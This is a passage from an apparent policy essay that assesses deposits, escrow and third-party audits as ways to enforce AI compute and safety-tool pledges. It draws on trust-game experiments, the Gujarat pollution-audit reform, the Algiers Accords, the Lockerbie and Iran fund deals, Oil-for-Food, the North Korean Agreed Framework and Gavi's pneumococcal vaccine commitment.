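The same thing could easily happen with compute. If the three laboratories each promise 2 units instead of 10 and all deliver, an auditor will report perfect compliance. But each laboratory gains only 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, a fifth of what it would gain if all three promised and delivered 10. A penalty makes this worse if it leads a cautious company to promise only what it would have supplied anyway. OpenAI might have offered much less than 20% in 2023 if it had been required to back the figure with a deposit.

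This result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because a deposit can make parties meet their targets without making them set ambitious ones. It does mean that the parties should negotiate the amounts before anyone volunteers a figure, and that a high compliance rate is weak evidence of success. The results may even be too optimistic an estimate for powerful states, which could refuse to pay a penalty after the fact, though money already in escrow would avoid that problem.

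### Deposits between two parties

The party that goes first in a swap needs some protection against the other. Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič (2009) studied this with 206 participants at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, in *Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?* In their version of the trust game, a sender and a responder each start with $10. The sender passes any whole number of dollars to the responder, the experimenters triple it, and the responder decides how much to return.

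In the deposit treatment, the responder could first give its entire $10 to the sender. The sender kept this money whatever happened next, so even a sender who passed on $10 and got nothing back ended up no worse off than without a trade. The gift might also change the sender's behaviour just by making it richer, so the researchers added a control treatment in which senders started with $20 and responders with nothing.

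| Treatment | Pairs | Average sent | Senders who sent all $10 | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 33 | $5.50 | 36% | $4.88 |
| Deposit available and given | 26 | $7.31 | 58% | $3.58 |
| Deposit available but not given | 8 | $3.75 | 25% | $2.75 |
| Control, $20 and $0 at the start | 26 | $4.73 | 35% | $2.38 |

Senders who received a deposit sent significantly more than those in the control treatment (p = 0.03). The difference from the basic game was weaker (p = 0.09). All 34 pairs in the deposit treatment taken together did not differ significantly from the control treatment or the basic game, so the option of a deposit alone didn't clearly raise trust. Senders who received no deposit sent the least, perhaps because they took its absence as a bad sign, but there were only eight of them.

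The deposit had no detectable effect on how much responders returned. This fits the theory, because responders had already given the money away and could not earn it back by behaving well. Responders who gave a deposit earned $18.00 on average, compared with $21.80 in the basic game, but the difference was not statistically significant. This kind of payment compensates the party that goes first but does not deter the other from cheating.

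An experiment by Bracht and Feltovich, which Servátka and colleagues summarise, is closer to escrow. The responder's money went into an escrow account. The responder got it back if the sender sent nothing or if the responder shared the surplus, and lost it by keeping the surplus. The sender received none of the forfeited money. The deposit's effect depended mainly on its size, and little on whether the responder chose to make it or the experimenter required it. If this carries over to AI, a government could require deposits from developers, and they would work nearly as well as voluntary ones.

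The amount at stake seems to matter more here than in the 2017 group experiment, perhaps because the responder moves last. The responder already knows what the sender did, so it doesn't need a small deposit to reassure it about the sender, but it is still tempted to keep the money. A company that has received another's model weights and still owes a safety tool is in the same position, so its deposit probably needs to be large enough to deter it from withholding the tool.

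A promise to pay compensation later is a poor substitute for money held in advance. Servátka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Andreoni in which sellers could offer a satisfaction guarantee. When the guarantee wasn't binding, only 17% of sellers honoured it, and buyers trusted sellers much less than when it was binding.

All of these trades were easy to judge because everyone could count the dollars that came back, whereas a company may have to use a safety tool for months before it knows whether the tool works. The pairs in the New Zealand experiment also met only once. Developers that deal with each other repeatedly have reputations to protect, which may make them more reliable than the students, but a single transfer of model weights could be worth more than future dealings.

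### Holding back part of the price

Construction contracts often use retainage, in which the buyer withholds part of the price until the work is complete, then decides how much to release, taking any defects into account. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Imbalanced Markets* (Walker, 2021) studies this arrangement in a laboratory market where sellers compete for a contract and the winner chooses what quality to deliver.

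Retainage improved quality significantly, but it also raised prices. Sellers face a risk because the buyer may claim defects in order to keep the withheld money. In a hypothetical example, a supplier wants 100 for its work, the contract withholds 20% of the payment, and the supplier expects to receive three quarters of the withheld amount. It therefore expects to receive 95% of its bid and has to bid about 105. When the contract withheld a large share, trade was more efficient but fewer suppliers took part.

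In a second experiment, Walker tested a more detailed, contingent contract, which his analysis suggested would make sellers more reliable. But sellers adjusted their bids strategically, and buyers rewarded good quality less than before. A third study found that late payment can contribute to higher prices and less competition when sellers value money less the later it arrives. An escrow agent that takes months to release funds could cause similar problems.

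A public fund that buys chip-hours for universities could easily set up retainage. It could reduce the suppliers' risk by placing the withheld money with an escrow agent and letting a certifier decide on its release. But losing bidders is a bigger problem in AI than in construction. If only five companies can supply the necessary compute, the fund loses a fifth of its possible suppliers each time one declines to bid.

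### Gujarat's auditors

The laboratory games have no certifier, because the experimenters always know who contributed. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied what happens when the person reporting has a reason to lie.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Formal safeguards required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant, and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

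The audits didn't work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system, leaving the other 240 under the usual one. The reform ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

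1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. **Fixed fees from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported, and the plant paid none of it.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability but not which plants the colleges would visit.
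4. **An accuracy bonus.** In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors there. They could then compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

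Under the usual system, 73% of the readings auditors reported for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the back-check readings were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The table shows the pattern across all the pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
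| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more violations at plants in the reformed system than at their other plants, so the drop in false reports can't easily be explained by better auditors choosing the new system.

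These figures also suggest roughly how much the reform might help a deposit scheme. Under the usual system, 44.3% of readings were over the limit but auditors reported only 15.5% as over, so they detected at most about 35% of violations. Under the reform, the same calculation gives at most about 86%. With no false alarms, the deposit in the three-laboratory example would have to exceed 14.3 at the lower detection rate but only 5.8 at the higher one. Pollution readings and compute deliveries are very different, but changing how auditors are paid could help a deposit scheme as much as a much larger deposit would.

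### Why the parts can't be separated

The trial can't show which of the four parts had the largest effect, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. This would be useful to know because a group of AI developers might, for example, accept back-checks but object to a lottery for auditors.

The parts probably also depend on one another. Higher pay gives an auditor no reason to be honest if nobody checks the reports. Back-checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

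Duflo and colleagues think the bonus had an effect of its own, and its timing provides some evidence for this. Pollution readings reported under the reform fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, with no similar jump under the usual system. However, every reformed plant got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump. The researchers also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants under the usual system, where back-checks were new.

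### Cleaner plants and fewer large violations

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner water. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the pollution estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

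The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When it found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where such action was likely.

The result is hard to apply to states because Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity, and no comparable body has authority over the United States or China. A deposit could supply the missing penalty if the escrow agent actually withholds it when a truthful audit report finds a violation. None of these experiments combined deposits and audits in this way.

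Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants, dozens of audit firms and standard procedures for measuring each pollutant. If five AI developers each had three audits a year, a 20% back-check rate would produce only three back-checks, too few to rank auditors by accuracy, so a scheme for AI would probably have to back-check most audits. It would also need agreement on what to measure, since two competent, honest assessors might test the same model and reach different conclusions.

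A powerful client could look for other ways around the system. Both groups of plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls just for the day. An AI company could prepare similarly for a scheduled evaluation. About 30% of plants in the reformed group filed no audit report in each year, no better than before the trial. Duflo and colleagues also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. Only a few organisations can assess advanced AI, so the auditor and the back-checker may know each other well from the start.

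The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and prevented $7,300 in harm, though they stress that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

### More frequent checks

The Gujarat team also tested more frequent inspections, as distinct from more honest audits. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an evaluation report on the same project, describes a second trial in which extra teams raised government inspections from about two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The report's preliminary explanation was that several steps still separate an inspection from a penalty.

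More frequent checking had a clearer effect in Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised trial in more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. Raising the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending, measured as the gap between a project's official costs and an independent estimate by engineers, by 8 percentage points. Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

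The two results are compatible because the Indonesian villages went from almost no risk of an audit to certainty, while the Gujarat plants already had regular inspections and got more of them. Developers whose compute pledges currently have no outside checks are closer to the Indonesian case, so a first round of guaranteed audits might achieve quite a lot.

However, the villages didn't hire the government auditors and had far less power to resist them than a large AI company or a state would have. The engineers could also inspect a finished road, while an auditor of past compute use would have to rely mostly on the developer's own records.

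## Escrow accounts between hostile states

Hostile governments have no regulator above them, but a few have traded with each other by depositing money with a third party. The best documented of these trades ended the detention of 52 Americans in Iran.

### The Algiers Accords, step by step

On 4 November 1979 militants in Tehran seized the US embassy and took its staff hostage. Ten days later the United States froze the Iranian government's assets. Each government then held something the other wanted, and neither was willing to hand it over first. Algeria mediated, and after both governments formally accepted the terms, it published them on 19 January 1981 as the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). The declaration and its companion documents are known as the Algiers Accords.

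The exchange had four steps:

1. The two governments chose a central bank that both could accept, the Bank of England, to hold the money. The account was in the name of Algeria's central bank, which acted as escrow agent.
2. On 20 January the United States moved about $8 billion of Iranian gold, securities and cash into escrow. The assets came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and from foreign branches of US banks.
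3. The Algerian government certified to its own central bank that all 52 Americans had safely left Iran.
4. The Algerian central bank then instructed the Bank of England to pay the money out.

Before step 3, either government could cancel the deal by giving 72 hours' notice. If Iran gave notice, the money would go back to the United States. If the United States gave notice, the money would stay in escrow for those 72 hours, and Iran could still earn it by letting the Americans leave in that time. Without this rule, the United States could have cancelled the deal while the Americans were boarding their plane.

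The order of the steps fits the theory of neutral holders. The money moved first because the bank could return it, while nobody could return the captives once they had left. The release condition was unusually easy to certify because it only required confirming that 52 known people had left the country. An AI agreement between governments would rarely have such a clear event to certify.

American banks needed legal protection to take part. In one of his last acts as president, Jimmy Carter signed *Executive Order No. 12276* (1981), which allowed the Treasury to compel the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to enter the escrow agreements. The order also protected people from lawsuits for following it in good faith.

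Escrow could not secure some of the promises, because they did not involve money. After certification, the United States also had to revoke its trade sanctions and withdraw its case at the International Court of Justice. The declaration's first clause, a US pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, had no certifier. Iran could take a dispute about these promises to arbitration, but only after the captives had left.

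Much of the money never reached Iran as cash. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, an arbitration court set up in The Hague under the Accords, described the payments in *Award No. ITL 63-A15 (I:G)-FT* (1986). The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion back to New York to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran, and kept $1.418 billion for other bank debts and disputed sums. That left about $2.87 billion for Iran to receive at once, or 36% of the $7.955 billion named in the Accords.

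### A dispute over leftover money

The $3.667 billion turned out to be too much. Over $4 million remained after the Federal Reserve Bank had repaid the loans on its list, and more came back when banks found that Iran had already paid some of the foreign lenders. With interest, the balance had grown to $485 million by March 1986.

The Accords specified who would receive any money left in the other accounts, but not in this one. The negotiators had drafted a rule that would have moved any excess into the account for other bank debts, but it was part of a technical document that Iran rejected, apparently for unrelated reasons.

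Iran wanted the excess immediately. The United States accepted that Iran would eventually get the money but argued that it should stay in New York until all claims against Iran had been paid and the two governments had negotiated a new agreement. The Tribunal ruled that the United States had promised to restore Iran's financial position as far as possible, so it had no legal basis for keeping money that the account no longer needed. The Tribunal gave the governments four months to agree on the amount. In May 1987, more than six years after the captives left, it ordered the United States to have the excess transferred immediately.

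This was also the only account that a party to the dispute controlled. The Federal Reserve Bank managed it alone, on behalf of the US government, while Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent for the others. The missing clause caused the dispute, but Iran had to sue because the money was in New York.

### The Security Account

The Accords also ended American companies' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and sent their claims to the Tribunal. The companies lost the court orders that had tied up Iranian property, so they needed some other assurance that Iran would pay if they won.

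The Security Account held money to pay the Tribunal's awards against Iran. As Iranian deposits arrived from banks inside the United States, half of each transfer went into the account until it held $1 billion, and the other half went to Iran. Whenever payments to claimants reduced the balance below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly. This duty would last until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it. Iran would then receive whatever was left.

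The money therefore both deterred Iran from defaulting and paid the claims, so a company that won its case didn't have to collect from the Iranian government.

The declaration allowed 30 days to make the banking arrangements for the account, but the parties did not sign the technical agreement until 17 August 1981, almost seven months after the declaration. The United States then immediately transferred $2.038 billion. Of this, $1 billion went into the Security Account and Iran received the rest.

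The holder this time was N.V. Settlement Bank, which the Dutch central bank managed. Anyone with a judgment against Iran could normally pursue its money in a Dutch bank, so both governments made agreements with the Netherlands to protect the funds. The US agreement, *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (Tractatenblad, 1981), made them immune from attachment (seizure by court order) and barred the bank from investing them in the United States or Iran. Iran's *Notawisseling* (Tractatenblad, 1981), from August, extended the immunity to the enforcement of court judgments. This prevented outside creditors from emptying the account before the Tribunal's claimants were paid.

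The governments soon disagreed about how to run the account. *Case A/1* (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1982) dealt with several of these disputes, including who should get the interest. The Accords had no rule for that either. The interest went into a separate account, and the Tribunal decided that Iran could use that money to top up the original one.

### Iran stops topping up

The balance often fell below the $500 million minimum, and for years Iran replenished it. On 5 November 1992, after some large awards, it dropped to $253.6 million, and Iran did not restore it. In 1996 the two governments agreed to add part of a settlement the United States owed Iran to the account, but that wasn't enough to reach the minimum.

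The United States filed a claim in September 1993, and the Tribunal decided it more than seven years later, in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). Iran argued that the account existed to pay claims and already held enough to do so. By its count, only two private claims were still pending, and they sought no more than $62 million before interest. Iran also pointed out that the United States had posted no security, and that other states had been allowed to reduce theirs as they paid off what they owed.

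The United States replied that the declaration required $500 million, whatever the remaining claims were worth. It also said that its pending counterclaim against Iran brought the total above $500 million.

The Tribunal sided with the United States. The text set a fixed minimum, and the parties could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank over time but had not. Iran's argument was also impossible to verify, because the only way to learn how much the remaining claims might cost was to decide them all.

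But the Tribunal wrote that it expected Iran to comply and saw no need to order it to pay. Iran still didn't pay, so the United States brought a new case. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Tribunal acknowledged that its expectation "did not materialize" and formally requested that Iran replenish the account. It added that it had no power to enforce its decisions.

The United States had suggested pressuring Iran by suspending work on Iran's own claims until it refilled the account. The Tribunal refused because its mandate was to decide claims, and it could hardly have done otherwise without new terms. But the refusal left Iran with little to lose by not paying, since the original exchange was complete and the Tribunal would keep hearing Iran's cases either way.

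The harm to claimants seems to have been small. Iran told the Tribunal in 2003 that it had paid every award to private American claimants, and promised to add money if a later award required it. The account therefore worked for paying claims, but the promise to add more money later failed, which was as hard to enforce as any other promise between the two governments. A larger initial deposit, released in stages as the number of claims fell, would not have depended on that promise.

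### Lockerbie

Other exchanges between hostile governments had quite different terms and results. The table compares the main ones.

| Arrangement | What the two sides had to deliver | Who certified it | What could be reversed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers Accords, 1981 | 52 captives; frozen assets | Algeria | The payment, until certification | Top-ups after 1992 |
| Lockerbie settlement, 2003 | Compensation; an end to sanctions | Nobody; the decisions were public | Unpaid instalments; the lifting of sanctions | The last condition missed its deadline |
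| Iran interim deal, 2013 | Limits on nuclear work; access to frozen money | UN nuclear inspectors | Later instalments; much of the nuclear work | Little at the time, but the final deal broke down |
| Oil-for-Food, 1996–2003 | Oil; food, medicine and other goods | Inspectors working for the UN | Payment, until goods arrived | Inflated prices hid bribes |
| North Korean reactors, 1994 | A freeze on plutonium production; two reactors | UN nuclear inspectors, for the freeze | The freeze | The reactors were never finished |

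The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 killed 270 people. In 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, $2.7 billion in total, and put the money in an escrow account at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. For each victim, the account would release $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

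These conditions hardly needed a certifier, because anyone could see whether sanctions had been lifted. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, in Resolution 1506, and the United States followed a year later. Together, these steps released 80% of the money.

The United States missed the deadline for the last condition, so Libya withdrew the remaining money, about $540 million, from escrow in early 2005. Washington removed Libya from the list in 2006, but the last payment had to be funded through a separate settlement between the two governments in 2008.

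The escrow agent followed the terms, but those terms made the families bear the loss when the US government missed the deadline, even though they had no control over its decisions. The arrangement also gave the families a reason to press for better relations with Libya, which was presumably part of its appeal to Libya. A deadline keeps a depositor's money from being locked up indefinitely, but this one expired before the political process it depended on was finished.

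### Paying Iran in instalments

In November 2013, Iran and six world powers agreed on an interim nuclear deal, the Joint Plan of Action. Iran would limit its nuclear work for six months and, among other things, dilute half of its most highly enriched uranium and convert the rest to a form harder to use in a weapon. In return, it would get limited relief from sanctions, including access to $4.2 billion of its oil revenue frozen in foreign banks.

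The US government's schedule divided the money into eight instalments between February and July 2014, six of $550 million and two of $450 million. Iran got the first $450 million instalment after finishing half of the dilution and the second after finishing all of it. The final instalment came on the last day of the six months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked Iran's work.

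No neutral agent held the money under instructions that both sides had accepted, so this was not escrow in the strict sense. The United States could stop the payments through its sanctions. Iran accepted that risk, perhaps because each instalment was small compared with the total and arrived within weeks of the last. If one side had cheated, the other would have lost roughly one instalment or one month of nuclear restraint.

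The plan held, and the parties extended it twice, with further payments of about $700 million a month, before reaching a full agreement in July 2015. The instalments helped both sides get through 18 months of negotiation, but they could not bind a later US president. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later resumed much of the work it had given up.

### The $6 billion in Qatar

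A more recent attempt to use Iranian money this way has gone badly. In 2023 the United States and Iran exchanged prisoners, and $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar for Iran to spend on humanitarian goods. Iran's access was effectively suspended after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October that year, according to the Zambian Observer's *Iran to get access to $6bn in frozen funds under interim deal*, which relays a Financial Times report. Unlike the money in 1981, the funds in Qatar were still subject to a US decision after the prisoners had gone home.

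The same money became part of the talks to end the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. A US official called the interim agreement reached that June "pay-for-performance", with no release until Iran acted, according to the New Indian Express' *US likely to release frozen Iranian assets worth 12 billion dollars* (2026). Iran announced that it would receive $12 billion in two equal instalments, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Says $12 Billion to Be Unfrozen Ahead of Rubio’s Gulf Tour*, but the United States had not confirmed any amount. Subash (2026) reported in *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar* that a week later Iran's president said the $6 billion in Qatar would be released, while US officials said Iran had received nothing.

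By October the mediators were trying a narrower exchange. Weiss (2026) reports in *Qatar, Pakistan propose releasing $6 billion to Iran* that Qatar and Pakistan proposed releasing about $6 billion in return for unannounced IAEA inspections. Where the money comes from is unclear, since Weiss describes it as interest on Iranian assets, while earlier reports describe it as the oil revenue itself.

Another plan would shorten the time one side is exposed. Adevărul's *Qatarul dorește să deblocheze active iraniene*, citing The Guardian, reports that the United States would lift sanctions first and Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route. Iran offered to do so within two days instead of seven, which would reduce but not eliminate the risk to the United States of going first.

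On 10 November 2026, Vedomosti's *Al Arabiya* (2026) reported that the United States was considering a release of up to $9 billion, although the US secretary of state had said the day before that a settlement was not close. Qatar has held the money throughout, and its foreign ministry has called it a key incentive in the negotiations, according to Tabnak's *قطر*. The parties therefore have a deposit and a holder, but they have not agreed on what Iran must do or whose confirmation would release the money.

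### Oil-for-Food

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions stopped Iraq's oil exports, and ordinary Iraqis suffered badly. Under Security Council Resolution 986, passed in 1995, Iraq could sell oil if the buyers paid into an escrow account that the UN controlled. Most of the money went to food, medicine and other civilian goods, and much of the rest went to compensation for victims of the invasion. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil through the programme between 1996 and 2003.

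The controls were fairly extensive. A commercial bank, Banque Nationale de Paris, held the account. UN officials and a Security Council committee reviewed contracts, and suppliers got paid only after inspectors confirmed that their goods had reached Iraq. But Iraq could choose its own oil buyers and suppliers.

It used this power to collect bribes. A supplier with goods worth $100, for example, would charge the escrow account $110 and pay $10 to the Iraqi government. The inspectors would then certify, correctly, that the goods had arrived. Oil buyers paid secret surcharges in a similar way.

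In 2005 an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found that more than 2,200 companies had been involved in these schemes and that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion through them. That sum is about 3% of the oil sales. Iraq made far more, around $11 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme.

The programme still delivered tens of billions of dollars' worth of goods. Its release condition covered whether the goods arrived but did little to check whether they were fairly priced, and both Iraq and the companies gained by cheating on the price. A fund that pays for compute could have the same problem if the recipient picks the supplier and the certifier only counts chip-hours.

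### The reactors that North Korea never got

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze the reactors and other facilities that could produce plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to organise the construction of two modern reactors, less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

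The agreement divided the exchange into stages, so neither side had to hand over everything at once. North Korea had to open its nuclear programme to full inspection after builders had finished a significant part of the reactor project, but before it received the key nuclear components. It would finish dismantling its old facilities only when both new reactors were complete.

But the stages were years apart, and nobody held a deposit as security against delay. An international consortium, funded mainly by South Korea and Japan, was to build the reactors but didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October, the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its plutonium facilities. The consortium formally ended the project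 in 2006, after completing about a third of the work and spending roughly $1.5 billion.

IAEA inspectors had monitored North Korea's plutonium freeze for eight years, and it had held. But they could not monitor uranium enrichment at a site they didn't know about, so an accurate certificate for the declared facilities gave limited reassurance about the country as a whole. North Korea could also reverse its side of the deal within weeks, while the consortium could not recover the money it had spent on a half-built power station.

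A deposit might have made delay more expensive, but it is hard to say who would have paid it. The United States depended on Congress to fund the fuel oil and on other governments for most of the construction money, and North Korea had little cash. Both sides may also have had little desire to reach the final stage.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

A count of the successes among these six arrangements would mean very little. If four of the six were successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 22% to 96%, even if the six were a random sample of all such deals.

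These six cases are not a random sample. People remember the Algiers Accords because they ended a famous crisis, and Oil-for-Food because it caused a scandal. A deal that collapsed before anyone deposited money may have left little public record, and two governments that made an exchange may have kept it secret. Omitting the collapsed deals would make escrow look more successful than it is, while omitting the secret exchanges would make it look less successful, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Three of the six cases also involve Iran and the United States, whose earlier dealings affected the later ones.

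Which accounts count as successes is also partly a matter of judgement. The Lockerbie account paid out 80% of its money on the agreed terms. Oil-for-Food fed people but also enriched the government it was meant to constrain. The Security Account was below its required minimum balance for years, but it apparently paid every private claimant.

The cases also don't show how much difference escrow made. Governments probably use it when they distrust each other but both want a deal, and some might have found another way to trade. A researcher estimating the effect would need similar disputes in which the parties negotiated without escrow, and few cases resemble the exchange of 52 detainees for $8 billion.

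## Programmes that pay on delivery or hold a shared reserve

Some aid and nuclear programmes have dealt with doubtful promises by having a funder commit to pay once a supplier has delivered. In others, donors buy a resource in advance and store it for whoever needs it. Neither approach requires a deposit from the supplier.

### A guaranteed price for a vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Vaccine companies had little reason to build factories for countries that could pay only a few dollars per dose. They also faced a hold-up problem. Once a company has built a factory, it can't get its investment back, so buyers can push the price down. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that companies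 therefore build too little capacity or never develop the vaccine. All three economists helped design the scheme it assesses.

An advance market commitment is a promise to top up the price of a future product if it meets a standard set beforehand. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, ran the first one. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* lists pledges totalling $1.5 billion: $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the UK, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation.

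Each donor signed a grant agreement with the World Bank and then paid over time, either on a fixed schedule or as the programme needed funds. The bank made manufacturers a binding offer of up to $1.5 billion. Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), which updated the contract between Gavi and the bank, places it under English law and sends disputes to three arbitrators in The Hague, with no appeal. The bank's role resembled an escrow agent's, except that it held signed promises as well as cash. Manufacturers could rely on its contract instead of predicting six donors' future budgets, although the contract allowed the bank to suspend or cancel the funds in certain events.

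A manufacturer had to get through several steps before it received any of the subsidy:

1. WHO checked the vaccine's quality and safety.
2. An independent committee decided whether the vaccine met the programme's product standard.
3. UNICEF, which bought the vaccines, signed a ten-year supply contract with the manufacturer at no more than $3.50 a dose.
4. The manufacturer supplied doses to countries that had asked for them, and Gavi requested the subsidy from the World Bank.

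Pneumococcus has many varieties, called serotypes. The standard, set out in WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, required a vaccine to cover those behind at least 60% of serious infections sampled in the target region. The vaccine also had to include serotypes 1, 5 and 14 and meet minimum requirements for efficacy, safety, dosing and packaging. According to Gavi, the committee could later relax the standard but not tighten it. This protected a company that had already built a factory to the original specification. The committee could also work quickly. Gavi records that in October 2017 it unanimously approved a new four-dose vial from the drug company GSK one day after WHO had cleared it.

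The programme aimed for 200 million doses a year, and each manufacturer's share of the subsidy matched its share of that target. A company that promised 50 million doses a year was entitled to $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of its 500 million doses. It would get up to $7 for each of the first 107 million doses and up to $3.50 for each of the other 393 million, an average of at most $4.25 if it sold them all.

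The link to capacity was important. Kremer and colleagues show that with a simple subsidy per dose, a lone supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

### What would have happened without the commitment

GSK and Pfizer won the first contracts in 2010. Annual supply rose from 3 million doses that year to 150 million in 2017, according to the final evaluation, available in French as Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). Together, the two companies invested about $500 million in capacity, but they had planned at least part of this before the programme began.

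Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. Some of the children would have been vaccinated without the commitment, so the estimate does not measure the effect of the commitment itself. The economists acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual".

Evaluators have tried to fill this gap by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with vaccines that Gavi supported without an advance commitment. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) found that 53 Gavi countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine within six years, compared with 19 for the rotavirus vaccine and 19 for the Hib vaccine, which prevents a form of meningitis. Kremer and colleagues calculate that if pneumococcal vaccination had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccination, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

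Much depends on whether rotavirus vaccine is a fair comparison. Until 2009, WHO restricted the ages at which children could receive it because an earlier product had caused a rare but serious side effect. Kremer and colleagues interpret the worse shortages of rotavirus vaccine as a sign that the commitment made companies expand faster, but the shortages could also reflect other differences between the vaccines.

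Boston Consulting Group also compared Gavi countries with the 50 next-poorest countries, only 20 of which had introduced the pneumococcal vaccine by 2015. But Gavi countries received a lot of other help. By March 2015 the commitment had paid out $851 million, while Gavi had spent a further $1.184 billion on the same vaccine. The evaluators concluded that they could not credit the results to the commitment alone.

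The evidence that the commitment sped up research is much weaker. Two suitable vaccines were already in late-stage development when the donors chose the disease. A third, from the Serum Institute of India, reached the market in 2020, five years later than planned. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, called the choice of disease flawed from the outset because a vaccine already existed. That choice also made the programme a poor test of whether a guaranteed price can lead to a new invention. The results are therefore more encouraging for a fund meant to increase the supply of a known product, such as compute, than for one meant to bring about a safety tool that nobody has built yet.

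Supply also fell short for the first three or four years. UNICEF had ordered less than the forecast demand to leave room for a third manufacturer, so GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they otherwise might have. Later, Gavi and UNICEF kept overestimating demand, which left manufacturers paying to store unsold vaccine and, according to Gavi's summary of the final evaluation, reduced their confidence in the forecasts. The binding price protected manufacturers against hold-up, but they still bore the risk that countries would order late.

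### A uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. A country that fears its supply could be cut off for political reasons may want its own enrichment plant, but such a plant can also make weapons material. The IAEA set up a fuel bank to offer such countries another source of uranium.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, offered money on the condition that others contributed $100 million. The Arms Control Association (2015) reports that the IAEA had more than that in funds and pledges when its board approved the nuclear fuel bank on 3 December 2010. NTI's condition was a little like the minimum membership in a deposit scheme, because each new contribution brought the total closer to the amount needed to release NTI's money.

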